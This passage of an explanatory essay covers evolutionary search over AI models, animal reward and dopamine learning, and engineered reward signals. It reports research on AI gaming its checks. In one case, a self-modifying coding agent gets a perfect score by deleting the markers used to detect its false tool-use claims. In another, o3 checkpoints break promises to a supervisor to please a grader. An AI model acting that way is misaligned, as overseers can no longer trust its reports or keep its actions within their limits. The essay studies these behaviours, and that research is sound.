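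Dailey and colleagues found that gains levelled off in a similar way when they tuned a model on Sudoku, with little further improvement beyond about 30 copies. They also tried applying only the change from the best of the 30 copies, scaled down to the size of a normal step. The model still improved, but less than when they averaged all the changes.

This explanation requires a trained model to be insensitive to most changes in its weights, which older research supports. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of combinations of parameters could work as well as adjusting all of them.

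*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested the role of pretraining more directly. Gan and Isola made 5,000 random variants of a pretrained model, kept the best 50 and had them vote on each answer. With the same amount of training computation, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models with up to eight billion parameters. Useful variants were more common among those of larger models, but useful variants of untrained networks were too rare to find by random guessing.

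A simple experiment shows how pretraining changes the search. Gan and Isola randomly altered the weights of small networks, some untrained and some trained to continue curves, then tested them on a straight line. The changes made almost no difference to the output of an untrained network. In networks trained on several kinds of curve, they produced many different continuations, some close to the line. Gan and Isola caution that part of the improvement in their language models came from better formatting of answers, as it did for some rival methods.

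Random changes may leave some of a model's abilities intact but damage others. Gan and Isola found that variants that improved at one task often got worse at others. Sideways movements also add up over many steps. Dailey and colleagues cite measurements from *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) that are within a few per cent of the drift expected from a random walk. In *Evolutionary Strategies Lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues argue that evolution strategies destroy a model's earlier abilities. However, Qiu and colleagues found that models tuned with evolution strategies to give short answers stayed closer to their original behaviour than those tuned using GRPO with similar rewards.

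### Language models that write the mutations

Evolution can also improve the programs that language models write. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) stores programs with their scores. It shows some of them to a Gemini language model, whose weights stay fixed, and the model proposes changes to the code. A human-written evaluator then automatically runs and scores each new program, and the better ones become starting points for later changes.

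AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It also found a rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Results were worse when the researchers removed the evolutionary loop and gave the model the same starting program every time, so selection added something beyond repeated guessing. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most and improved on several.

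The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves a programming assistant made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The assistant rewrites this code, including the parts it uses to make these changes, while the language model stays the same. The system tests each version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of those that can still edit code, even if they score poorly. It is more likely to choose parents with high scores and few offspring. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which contains real software faults, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a test in several programming languages. Removing either the archive or the assistant's ability to improve its own editing reduced the gains.

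A version with a mediocre score may still have excellent descendants. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) therefore chooses parents by estimating how well their descendants perform, and reports better results with less computation. This estimate is closer to biological fitness than the parent's own score, though people still choose the tests that the descendants must pass. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the system rewrite the procedure that generates its modifications, and applies this to tasks other than programming.

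### What the search starts from

The most useful of these systems all begin with a model trained by gradient descent. Gan and Isola's results suggest that this is the main reason evolutionary search now works on such large networks, since the same random changes achieve almost nothing in an untrained one. AlphaEvolve benefits because Gemini has learned from human-written code, so its changes are far more likely to be useful than random edits. Sarkar and colleagues showed with a small language model that gradient descent isn't necessary, but their method took 180 times as much chip time, so it is hardly a practical replacement.

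Evolutionary search can work without a slope, as it did with program code and whole-number weights, but it still needs a score. In each of these systems, people wrote the score or the tests behind it. That works well for arithmetic and matrix multiplication, where a short program can check the answer, but many goals are harder to check. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked their system to stop the language model from falsely claiming to have used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false claims.

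## How did selection for reproduction give animals reward and punishment?

An animal can't learn how to behave from its reproductive success, because the result comes too late and too rarely. A bird that raises its first chicks at age one has already made thousands of choices about what to eat, where to sleep and when to flee. The number of chicks doesn't show which of those choices helped, and a bird that dies from a bad choice can't learn from it. Animals learn instead from what happens soon after they act, such as a sweet taste, a full stomach, a burn or a fright.

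### Selection doesn't teach the individual

Turing defined a punishment as a signal that makes whatever came just before it less likely to recur. People often say that evolution rewards some behaviour and punishes the rest, but death and childlessness are not punishments in Turing's sense. A dead animal can't learn, and an animal that leaves no young can live to old age without anything in its brain registering that fact.

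Death and childlessness change the makeup of a population. Suppose that some mice are afraid of the smell of foxes from birth and others aren't. Foxes eat more of the fearless mice, so the next generation contains a larger share of fearful ones, even though no mouse has learned anything. A fearful mouse that smells a fox near one path can then learn to avoid that path. This change happens in one mouse's brain and is lost when the mouse dies. Selection is the outer loop, and learning from fear is the inner loop that runs within each mouse's life.

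Selection can thus explain why an animal has a signal that steers its learning. It doesn't explain why the signal feels like anything.

Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that pleasure and pain aren't features of the outside world, so an animal has to evolve the tendency to find helpful conditions pleasant and harmful ones painful. Animals can also learn to value new things, as a dog learns to value the sound of a tin opener. But that learning depends on an earlier evaluation, in this case that food is good. If the dog had learned that too, it would have needed a still earlier evaluation. Batali and Grundy conclude that at least one evaluation must be innate.

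Hinton and Nowlan's simulation of learning and evolution did not address this problem, because the experimenters told each organism when it had found the right answer. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let the evaluation evolve. Their simulated organisms inherited two neural networks, one that chose actions and one that evaluated the results and trained the first. Evolution and learning together produced lasting populations more successfully than either did alone. However, the evaluating network received the organism's health and energy as inputs, which determined whether it died or reproduced.

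Batali and Grundy's simulated organisms each lived in a tiny world with 16 possible states and four actions, and their networks received only the number of the current state in binary. In some of these worlds, the organisms evolved fairly accurate evaluations, and populations that learned did better than populations with fixed behaviour. The evaluations also had systematic errors, which often improved behaviour.

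### The best reward may differ from the goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a mathematical problem. Given a particular kind of learner and a range of environments, they asked which reward function would lead to the highest fitness. Their answer, the optimal reward function, is

r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)], with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here A is the learner and r is a candidate reward function. M is an environment drawn at random from the range P, h is the history of the learner's life there, and F(h) is its fitness. E means the average over many such lives, and "arg max" means the reward function with the highest average. If wet and dry years are equally common, a reward function that leads to six offspring in every year is better than one that leads to ten in wet years and none in dry years, because it averages six offspring rather than five.

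The learner never receives the fitness function F and tries only to collect as much reward as possible. The outer search compares reward functions by the fitness that results. Because the search includes the reward function that rewards fitness directly, the best reward function it finds can't do worse than that one. The experiments tested how much better it could do, and why.

In the first experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal added one to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. After a drink, it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The locations of the food and water varied from life to life, so each animal had to learn where to go.

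The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and large rewards for having just eaten. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but the penalty had to be about right. If it was too large, animals drank plenty but ate too little. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, later used an evolutionary algorithm to find better reward functions for the same world than this exhaustive search had.

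The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. When the animal opened a closed box, the food inside escaped unless the animal ate it on the next step. In one version, both boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the animal did during those steps could raise its fitness. Even so, the best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger less unpleasant while the animal was opening a box. Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared, whereas those with a fitness-based reward still had to learn how to get it. Singh and colleagues compare the early period to play in childhood.

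A third experiment, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, added later, produced a much larger difference. A simulated bird searched three short corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The reward combined eating with novelty:

r = 0.147 × (1 if just fed, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/*c*)

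where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action last taken two steps ago has a novelty of 0.5, and one last taken 50 steps ago has a novelty of 0.98. The search found the two weights.

| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty | 408.7 |

The bird that got a reward only for eating did worse than one that moved at random. It planned its route using a record of what had happened in each place, and it got stuck because this record wrongly predicted worms where it had found them before. Adding a reward for novelty kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor.

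These experiments show that selection could favour rewards for drinking, play and exploration, but not that it did so in real animals. Meals stood in for offspring, and the researchers chose what the rewards could depend on. They included novelty because they expected exploration to help.

### Why limited learners need other rewards

The bird's reward for novelty partly made up for its faulty memory. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) compared this bird with one that remembered which corridors it had already searched. The bird with the better memory ate about 0.115 worms per step, while the forgetful bird with the novelty reward ate about 0.075, nearly two thirds as much.

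They also tested birds that could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The worm was never more than eight steps from being eaten, so a bird that planned eight steps ahead did as well as possible with a reward for eating alone. A bird that planned fewer steps often couldn't plan far enough to reach the worm, and a reward for novelty helped it, in some cases as much as planning two steps further did. A bird that didn't plan at all moved at random whatever the reward.

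The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels reached a similar conclusion by a different route. As Singh and colleagues report, they argued that someone who fully understood how the world works would leave more descendants by caring only about descendants than by also valuing food and sex for their own sake. No animal understands the world that well. A rabbit that can't work out how a meal will affect the size of its next litter can still eat when it is hungry.

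Life is also too short for animals to learn the best behaviour by trial and error from fitness alone. The simulated animals could have done so given unlimited time in a stable world, at least where they could observe everything relevant. But they spent much of their lives learning, and their fitness depended on their whole lives, including the mistakes they made while learning.

Selection builds into the reward function what was true in nearly all the environments, such as that food comes from boxes, and learning adds what is true in one of them, such as where the boxes are. A reward function can therefore reward behaviour that no longer helps an animal reproduce if something that was true for all its ancestors changes, as when contraception separates sex from reproduction.

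### Hunger, thirst and curiosity

An older theory traced all rewards to the body's needs. The psychologist Clark Hull argued in the 1940s that a lack of food or water creates a drive, and that animals repeat whatever reduces it. He held that other things become rewarding only by association, because they predict that a drive will soon be reduced. The theory grew out of research on homeostasis, the way the body keeps quantities such as temperature within the range needed for survival.

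Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin gave this idea a modern form in 2014. In their model, each bodily quantity *hᵢ* has an ideal level *hᵢ**, and the drive measures the total distance from those levels:

D = (Σ |*hᵢ** − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it. With a single quantity, *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is the square of the shortfall. An animal three units short of water then has a drive of 9. Drinking one unit lowers the drive to 4, which gives a reward of 5. The next two units give rewards of 3 and 1. A fourth takes the animal past its ideal level and gives a reward of −1, so the same amount of water is now a punishment.

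The model explains why food and water lose their appeal, but bodily needs don't account for everything that animals find rewarding. Singh and colleagues list many exceptions. Animals that aren't hungry still prefer some foods to others, and will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain. Hungry rats sometimes explore before eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new place. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window.

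Keramati and Gutkin could account for some of this by assuming that the brain estimates from taste how much a food will reduce the drive, so a sweetener with no calories can still be rewarding. Curiosity is harder to explain. Hull's followers could say that animals enjoy exploring because it has led to food in the past, but children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned this. Rewards learned by association also fade when the food stops coming, but the appeal of exploration doesn't. One could add a need for information to the list of bodily quantities, but a theory that can add a need for every new behaviour doesn't explain much.

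A simpler explanation is that curiosity, like hunger, is innate because it helped earlier animals leave descendants. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis describe a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that curiosity rewards a learner for improving its predictions, not for already being right. A learner rewarded for being right could get its reward by watching a blank wall, which is easy to predict.

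### Learning from surprise

Once an animal has a reward signal, it still has to work out which earlier events led to it. In the most influential account, it does this by learning from the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward it expected and what it got:

δ = *r* + γV(next) − V(now)

The animal's prediction error is δ = *r* + γV(next) − V(now). V(now) is the total future reward the animal expects from its present situation, and V(next) is what it expects from the next one. The reward it receives in between is *r*, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. After each step, the animal adds αδ to V(now), where α sets how fast it learns. Fitness doesn't appear in the formula, but selection affects the result through whatever determines *r*.

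Suppose a tone sounds at an unpredictable moment, a light follows it, and then the animal gets juice worth 1. All values start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. On the first trial, only the juice produces an error. That error is 1, and it raises the value of the light to 0.5. On the second trial, the light produces a positive error because it now has value, so the tone gains value too.

| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Value of the tone afterwards | Value of the light afterwards |
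|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The error gradually moves back from the juice to the first event that predicts it. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error at the expected time is 0 − 1 = −1.

The same rule explains an effect that the psychologist Leon Kamin found in rats. If a tone already predicts food perfectly and an experimenter adds a light, the rat learns almost nothing about the light, even though it appears with food every time. The rat already expects the food, so there is no error to learn from.

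### What dopamine neurons do

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague found that macaques' dopamine neurons, brain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine, behaved much like δ. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or at a signal that predicted one. These neurons didn't react to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward didn't come.

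Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. When researchers used light to switch on rats' dopamine neurons in a version of Kamin's experiment, the rats learned about the second signal as if the food had been a surprise. Suppressing the neurons had effects like those of getting less reward than expected.

Dopamine responses also depend on what the body needs. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) gave rats their fill of either food or sugar solution, then let them choose between the two. Dopamine release fell for whichever they had just consumed, and returned to its earlier pattern once the rats were hungry again. This fits a combination of the two theories, in which bodily need helps set *r* and the prediction error spreads its effects to earlier events.

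Not all dopamine neurons behave like δ. Dudhabhate and Costa write that the pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, and that many others behave quite differently. Even in the nucleus accumbens, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the simplest version of the theory rules out. Modified versions can produce this rise. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that the rise depends on the time between trials. Prediction-error models can be adjusted to fit this too, but according to the study, it is unclear whether any basic principle predicts the necessary adjustment.

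The most direct recent challenge comes from Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They trained thirty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. Mice with a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average before they began licking at the tone, while mice with ten minutes between trials needed 8.8. Both groups took about an hour and a half, so nine tenths of the first group's trials apparently taught them nothing extra. The pattern weakened at longer gaps. Had it held, mice with an hour between trials would have learned in 1.3 trials, but they took 3.6.

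Burke and colleagues explain this with a model in which animals learn backwards. When a reward arrives, the brain updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before a reward, and then converts this into the chance that a reward follows the tone:

p(reward | tone) = p(tone | reward) × p(reward)/p(tone)

If the tone came before 90 per cent of rewards, and rewards occurred in 10 per cent of time periods and tones in 12 per cent, the chance of a reward after a tone would be 0.9 × 0.10/0.12, or 75 per cent. For these three percentages to cover the same stretch of the past, each reward has to change the estimate more when rewards are rare. A standard prediction-error model didn't reproduce the results. A version with its learning rate adjusted for the gap between rewards matched the mice's behaviour more closely, but not their dopamine responses.

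Qian and colleagues found evidence for prediction errors. In their experiment, extra rewards weakened a learned association more when they came without warning than when another cue came before them, which suggests that animals predict forwards from cues to rewards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike, so the second helped to preserve the association with the first. The two sides disagree about how brains connect rewards with their causes, and selection could have favoured either method. Neither side's results cast doubt on the view that animals inherit the reward signals they learn from.

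### Punishment and pain

In the prediction-error formula, a punishment is a negative reward. If a tone regularly comes before a shock worth −1, the value of the tone falls to −1. If the shock doesn't come after the tone, the error is 0 − (−1) = 1, so relief works like a reward and can teach an animal to repeat whatever it did to avoid the shock.

The formula leaves out a difference between harm and a missed meal. An animal can miss many meals and learn from each, but the first predator it fails to escape may kill it. Selection should therefore favour alarms that often go off when there is no danger. If fleeing uses one unit of energy and failing to flee from a real predator does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 units, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000, even though nearly all alarms near that threshold would be false. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse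 calls this the smoke detector principle. It would help explain why much fear and pain seems excessive in any single case.

Pain helps protect people from injury. The few who are born unable to feel it often bite their tongues, burn themselves and walk on broken bones as children, and many damage their joints permanently. Besides teaching an animal to avoid harm, pain continues after an injury and makes the animal rest and protect the damaged part, which helps even if the animal learns nothing from the accident.

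Reward and punishment use partly separate circuits. Pain starts in its own nerve endings, which respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to cause damage. The amygdala, a region deep in the brain, is important for learning what to fear. The circuits overlap in a small structure called the lateral habenula, whose cells fire when an animal is punished or doesn't get a reward it expected. Their activity suppresses many dopamine neurons.

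Dopamine neurons alone would be poorly suited to signalling how bad something is. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) point out in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* that these neurons fire slowly even at rest. One that normally fires five times a second can easily speed up to 25, but it can't drop below zero. A large punishment and a small disappointment might therefore produce similar responses, which is one reason to expect a separate signal for harm.

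Dopamine is involved in unpleasant experiences as well as pleasant ones. Yawata, Shikano and colleagues (2023) observed dopamine release in mice before unpleasant events that the mice had sought out (*Mesolimbic dopamine release precedes actively sought aversive stimuli in mice*). Burke and colleagues found that learning about shocks follows the same timing rule as learning about sugar water. When the time between shocks was three times as long, mice needed a third as many shocks to learn to freeze at the warning signal, and their dopamine responses changed at a matching rate. Learning from reward and learning from punishment may therefore follow a common rule, even where they start from different nerves.

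Pain also has separable parts. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage to a brain region called the insula, can recognise that a pinprick is painful but don't mind it, and often don't pull away.

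## Can the reward and punishment of animals be recreated in machines?

People with pain asymbolia feel pain but are not distressed by it, which shows that the parts of punishment can occur separately even in a human brain. Engineers already routinely build some of these parts into machines, including a signal that scores the machine's behaviour and a rule for learning from the score. It is harder to produce a signal that nobody wrote, and harder still to say whether a low score matters to the machine.

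### How a score changes a language model

GRPO, one of the methods that Qiu and colleagues compared with evolution strategies, shows how developers reward and penalise language models. Suppose a model solves a certain arithmetic problem 25 per cent of the time. It writes four answers, picking words at random according to its own probabilities. A checking program gives the one correct answer 1 and the three wrong answers 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answer did 0.75 better than average and each wrong one did 0.25 worse. Researchers call these differences advantages. Training then adjusts the weights to raise

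(1/*n*) Σ Aᵢ ln p(answerᵢ)

where *n* is the number of answers, Aᵢ is the advantage of each and p is the probability that the model would write it. This makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the model has only two possible answers, right and wrong, with internal scores *a* and *b*. The probability of the right answer is then eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). When this is 25 per cent, *b* is 1.10 higher than *a*, and the slope of the formula above is 0.1875 for *a* and −0.1875 for *b*. One update with a step size of 1 therefore shrinks the gap to 0.72 and raises the probability of the right answer to about 33 per cent. GRPO usually also divides the advantages by their standard deviation and limits how far one update can move the model.

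If all four answers had been wrong, each would have matched the average and the model would not have changed, just as selection does nothing in a population of identical wolves. Whether the scores are positive or negative doesn't matter. If the program had given 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the average would have been −0.75, but the advantages would still have been 0.75 and −0.25, and the model would have changed in the same way.

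Explicit penalties are nonetheless common. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* describes a network that learned to uncover coloured tiles. It got 1 point for a red tile, −1 for a blue one and −2 for choosing a tile it had already uncovered. The advantage was the reward minus the network's prediction of it.

GRPO's advantage is close to the prediction error that many dopamine neurons seem to signal, since both compare what happened with what the learner expected. An animal's prediction errors can move back to the particular tone or light that came before the food. GRPO is much cruder at identifying which steps led to the result. It gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed proof becomes less likely along with the mistake. The method still works because, over many attempts, correct steps turn up more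 often in correct answers.

The score also never enters the network. The training program uses it to calculate new weights after the model has finished writing, whereas a mouse tastes sugar water with the same brain that decides what to do next. Once developers release a model, its weights normally stay fixed, so an angry user changes the text the model is responding to but doesn't train the model.

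Living neurons may also need less practice than reinforcement learning algorithms. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, cultures of human brain cells improved more within short game sessions than three of these algorithms did. The comparison is narrow because it measures improvement from each learner's own starting level.

Another difference is that animals have several needs at once. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that some of these needs are limits the animal must stay within and can't be combined into one quantity to maximise. Suppose a day's foraging brings 10 units of food and a 4 per cent risk of death, while hiding brings neither. An animal that has to keep its average daily risk at or below 2 per cent does best by foraging on half its days. A reward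 that subtracts a fixed penalty for each percentage point of risk never makes this the single best choice. If the penalty is below 2.5 units of food, foraging every day scores highest, and if it is above, hiding every day does.

This is a sound objection to describing an animal's motives with a single number, but it is a smaller obstacle to building a machine, because an engineer can adjust the penalty during training until the average risk reaches the intended level.

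### Does the system come to want the reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that training by methods like the one above won't generally produce a system that wants reward, which he calls a reward optimiser. He defines this as a system that would reliably rather get reward without finishing its task than finish the task without reward. Textbooks often suggest otherwise by describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward.

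Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins as it works, so each press strengthens whatever connects seeing rubbish with picking it up. Because the robot has never acted on a thought about the button, it has no particular reason to press it, even if it later learns what the button does. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up.

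Turner argues that selecting systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, since evolution selected for inclusive fitness but didn't produce animals that pursue it. Selection for reward also favours anything that always comes with reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

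The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano answered in the comments that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will score higher by choosing actions it expects to score well than by simply trying to do the task. Gradient descent should therefore come to favour systems that aim for the score. Lukas Finnveden added that this difference shows up constantly when people give the scores, because a system can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like. Christiano also thought the human case was weak evidence, since the brain does much more than search for behaviour that gets a high reward.

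Steven Byrnes took a position between the two. He claimed only that a system *won't necessarily* try to maximise reward. Early in training, reward and success at the task usually occur together, so the system might come to want either or both. Turner himself allows for weaker desires about reward, and he guesses that most people would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure.

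Turner's robot example applies less well to language models. The robot had no thoughts about reward for the button to strengthen, but a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before its reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about what a grader wants and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner acknowledges in his essay that he hadn't analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.

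*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A model that tries to please its grader (the automated process that scores it) behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader and the developers agree. To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers made the grader and the developers disagree.

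They trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as news articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

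| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports a similar effect in a test where the model could falsify records. In tests of coding style, the models also followed the grader's preference more often as training went on. When the documents described conflicts between users, developers and an invented EU law, with no grader involved, the differences changed much less during training.

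The experiment measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. It is reasonable to infer that the model was pursuing the grader's approval, but the experiment didn't measure this directly. Højmark and colleagues point out that the results don't show whether the model valued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The results also don't refute Turner's narrower claim, because a model that broke its promise also finished the task. One suggestion in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, an online dispute about similar behaviour, is that a Claude model was obeying something like an overpowering urge and had no goal of satisfying anyone. A fixed urge fits the o3 results poorly, because changing the model's beliefs was enough to change its behaviour.

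### Rewards that nobody wrote

Natural selection produced animals' reward signals, whereas engineers designed the graders in these experiments. Fully recreating the animal case would require an outer loop to produce the reward as well.

Ackley and Littman recreated reward and punishment in simulated organisms in 1991. Each organism's evaluating network was fixed for life, so only selection could improve it. Evolution and learning together worked better than either alone, but the population they followed in detail eventually died out. An evolved reward system can therefore work for a while without being good enough to keep a population alive.

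Thirty years later, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, searched for reward signals in the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the learner's paddle. Each signal gave 0 or 1 for a ball in each region, so there were eight possible signals. They trained a separate network on each candidate signal and tested it after every million time steps. They then dropped the worst signal for each of three goals and added new ones.

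| Goal | Ball behind opponent | Ball between paddles | Ball behind learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Losing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping the ball in play | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The signal for winning is the one most people would have written. The signal for losing contains no information, and it survived because a network that learns nothing still loses nearly every point. The signal for long rallies is less obvious because it also rewards winning a point, even though that ends the rally.

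These rewards evolved only in a limited sense. People chose the regions and the three goals, and a search could try all eight signals. If the reward could be 0 or 1 at each of 1,000 time steps, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible signals. Each candidate also needs its own training run, so a search that tests 100 rewards in each of 50 generations needs 5,000 runs. Researchers can run that many in Pong, but not with the largest language models.

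Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the outer loop by writing a reward that matches fitness. At each time step, an agent *i* in their simulated world receives

rᵢ = Σⱼ k(gᵢ, gⱼ)

where the sum covers every living agent *j*, including *i* itself, and k is the share of genes that the two have in common. In a version with 32 genes, an agent with one living offspring that shares 16 of them, and one stranger that shares 4, gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 1.625. When it dies, it receives a last reward for the copies of its genes that survive it, with later copies counting for less.

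In a simpler version where relatives were identical, agents first learned to find food and attack anyone nearby. As their numbers grew, they often killed relatives, until they learned to recognise and spare them. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began letting younger relatives kill them and take their food. The researchers also trained agents with CMA-ES, a type of evolution strategy. When the best two families from each method shared a world, the CMA-ES families soon died out. However, the comparison used small networks, and CMA-ES wasn't designed for a world where competitors are also learning.

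This reward is possible only in a simulation, because it requires knowing the genes of every living agent. It also differs from Hamilton's relatedness, which compares two individuals with the population at large, because it always gives some value to a stranger that happens to share some genes. Abrantes and colleagues don't claim that their reward is the best possible, and Singh and colleagues' experiments suggest that limited learners often do better with rewards for things like drinking or exploring. The agents also differ from animals in an important way, because they learn directly from the success of their genes, which no animal can perceive.

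Researchers have had more success using machines to find learning rules than to find rewards. According to *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, earlier projects used evolution strategies to find a rule for updating a network, or learned a reward function that encouraged useful exploration, but the results carried over only to similar tasks. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, went further. In that study, a large population of agents learned in different environments, all using one shared network to turn their rewards and predictions into changes to their weights. The shared network started random, so at first the agents learned nothing useful.

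The outer loop measured the agents' performance and adjusted the shared network to improve it. A rule developed on 57 Atari games then successfully trained new agents in games not used to develop it, and matched or beat many rules designed by people. A second rule, developed on 103 environments, performed better. The agents also made some predictions whose meaning nobody had set in advance, and a few of these anticipated large rewards.

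Like natural selection, the system has an outer loop and a population, but Oh and colleagues calculated a gradient through the agents' learning instead of killing off the worst agents and copying the best. The system discovered something like animals' dopamine learning rule but nothing like hunger, because the rewards still came from the games. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons between methods of this kind, so it is hard to say whether selection would have done as well.

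### Machines with something to lose

A starving animal's body breaks down, whereas a network with a low score keeps running. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this is why a machine that gets its reward function from an engineer has no goals of its own. In their view, adding a reward for curiosity doesn't help, because people write that objective too.

Animals don't choose to feel hunger, so the objection to machine reward can't depend only on who set the goal. Hamidi and Deacon argue that an organism must keep rebuilding itself or cease to exist, which makes success and failure real for the organism and not just for an observer. Evolution can't be the source of this self-rebuilding, because it can't start until there are things that survive and copy themselves.

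Hamidi and Deacon find a possible source of reward and punishment in a simple chemical system that Deacon calls an autogen. One set of molecules speeds up its own production, and a by-product of the reaction forms a shell around them. Either process alone would soon use up its materials and stop. Together they limit each other, and if the shell breaks, the reaction starts again and repairs it. Hamidi and Deacon admit that they haven't shown how anything similar works in a brain. If they are right about what is needed, no current AI system comes close to having it, since people build the chips and supply the electricity.

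In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that have to keep their internal states within a safe range, as animals do with temperature and blood sugar. Soft bodies full of sensors would make the robots easier to damage and better at detecting damage. They argued that such a robot would have a reason of its own to prefer one outcome to another, and might develop something equivalent to feeling.

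In *Need Is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in software. They trained networks to recognise images of digits and clothes. The images also affected how fast each network could learn, and recognising them correctly helped the network keep itself in working order. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which image, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

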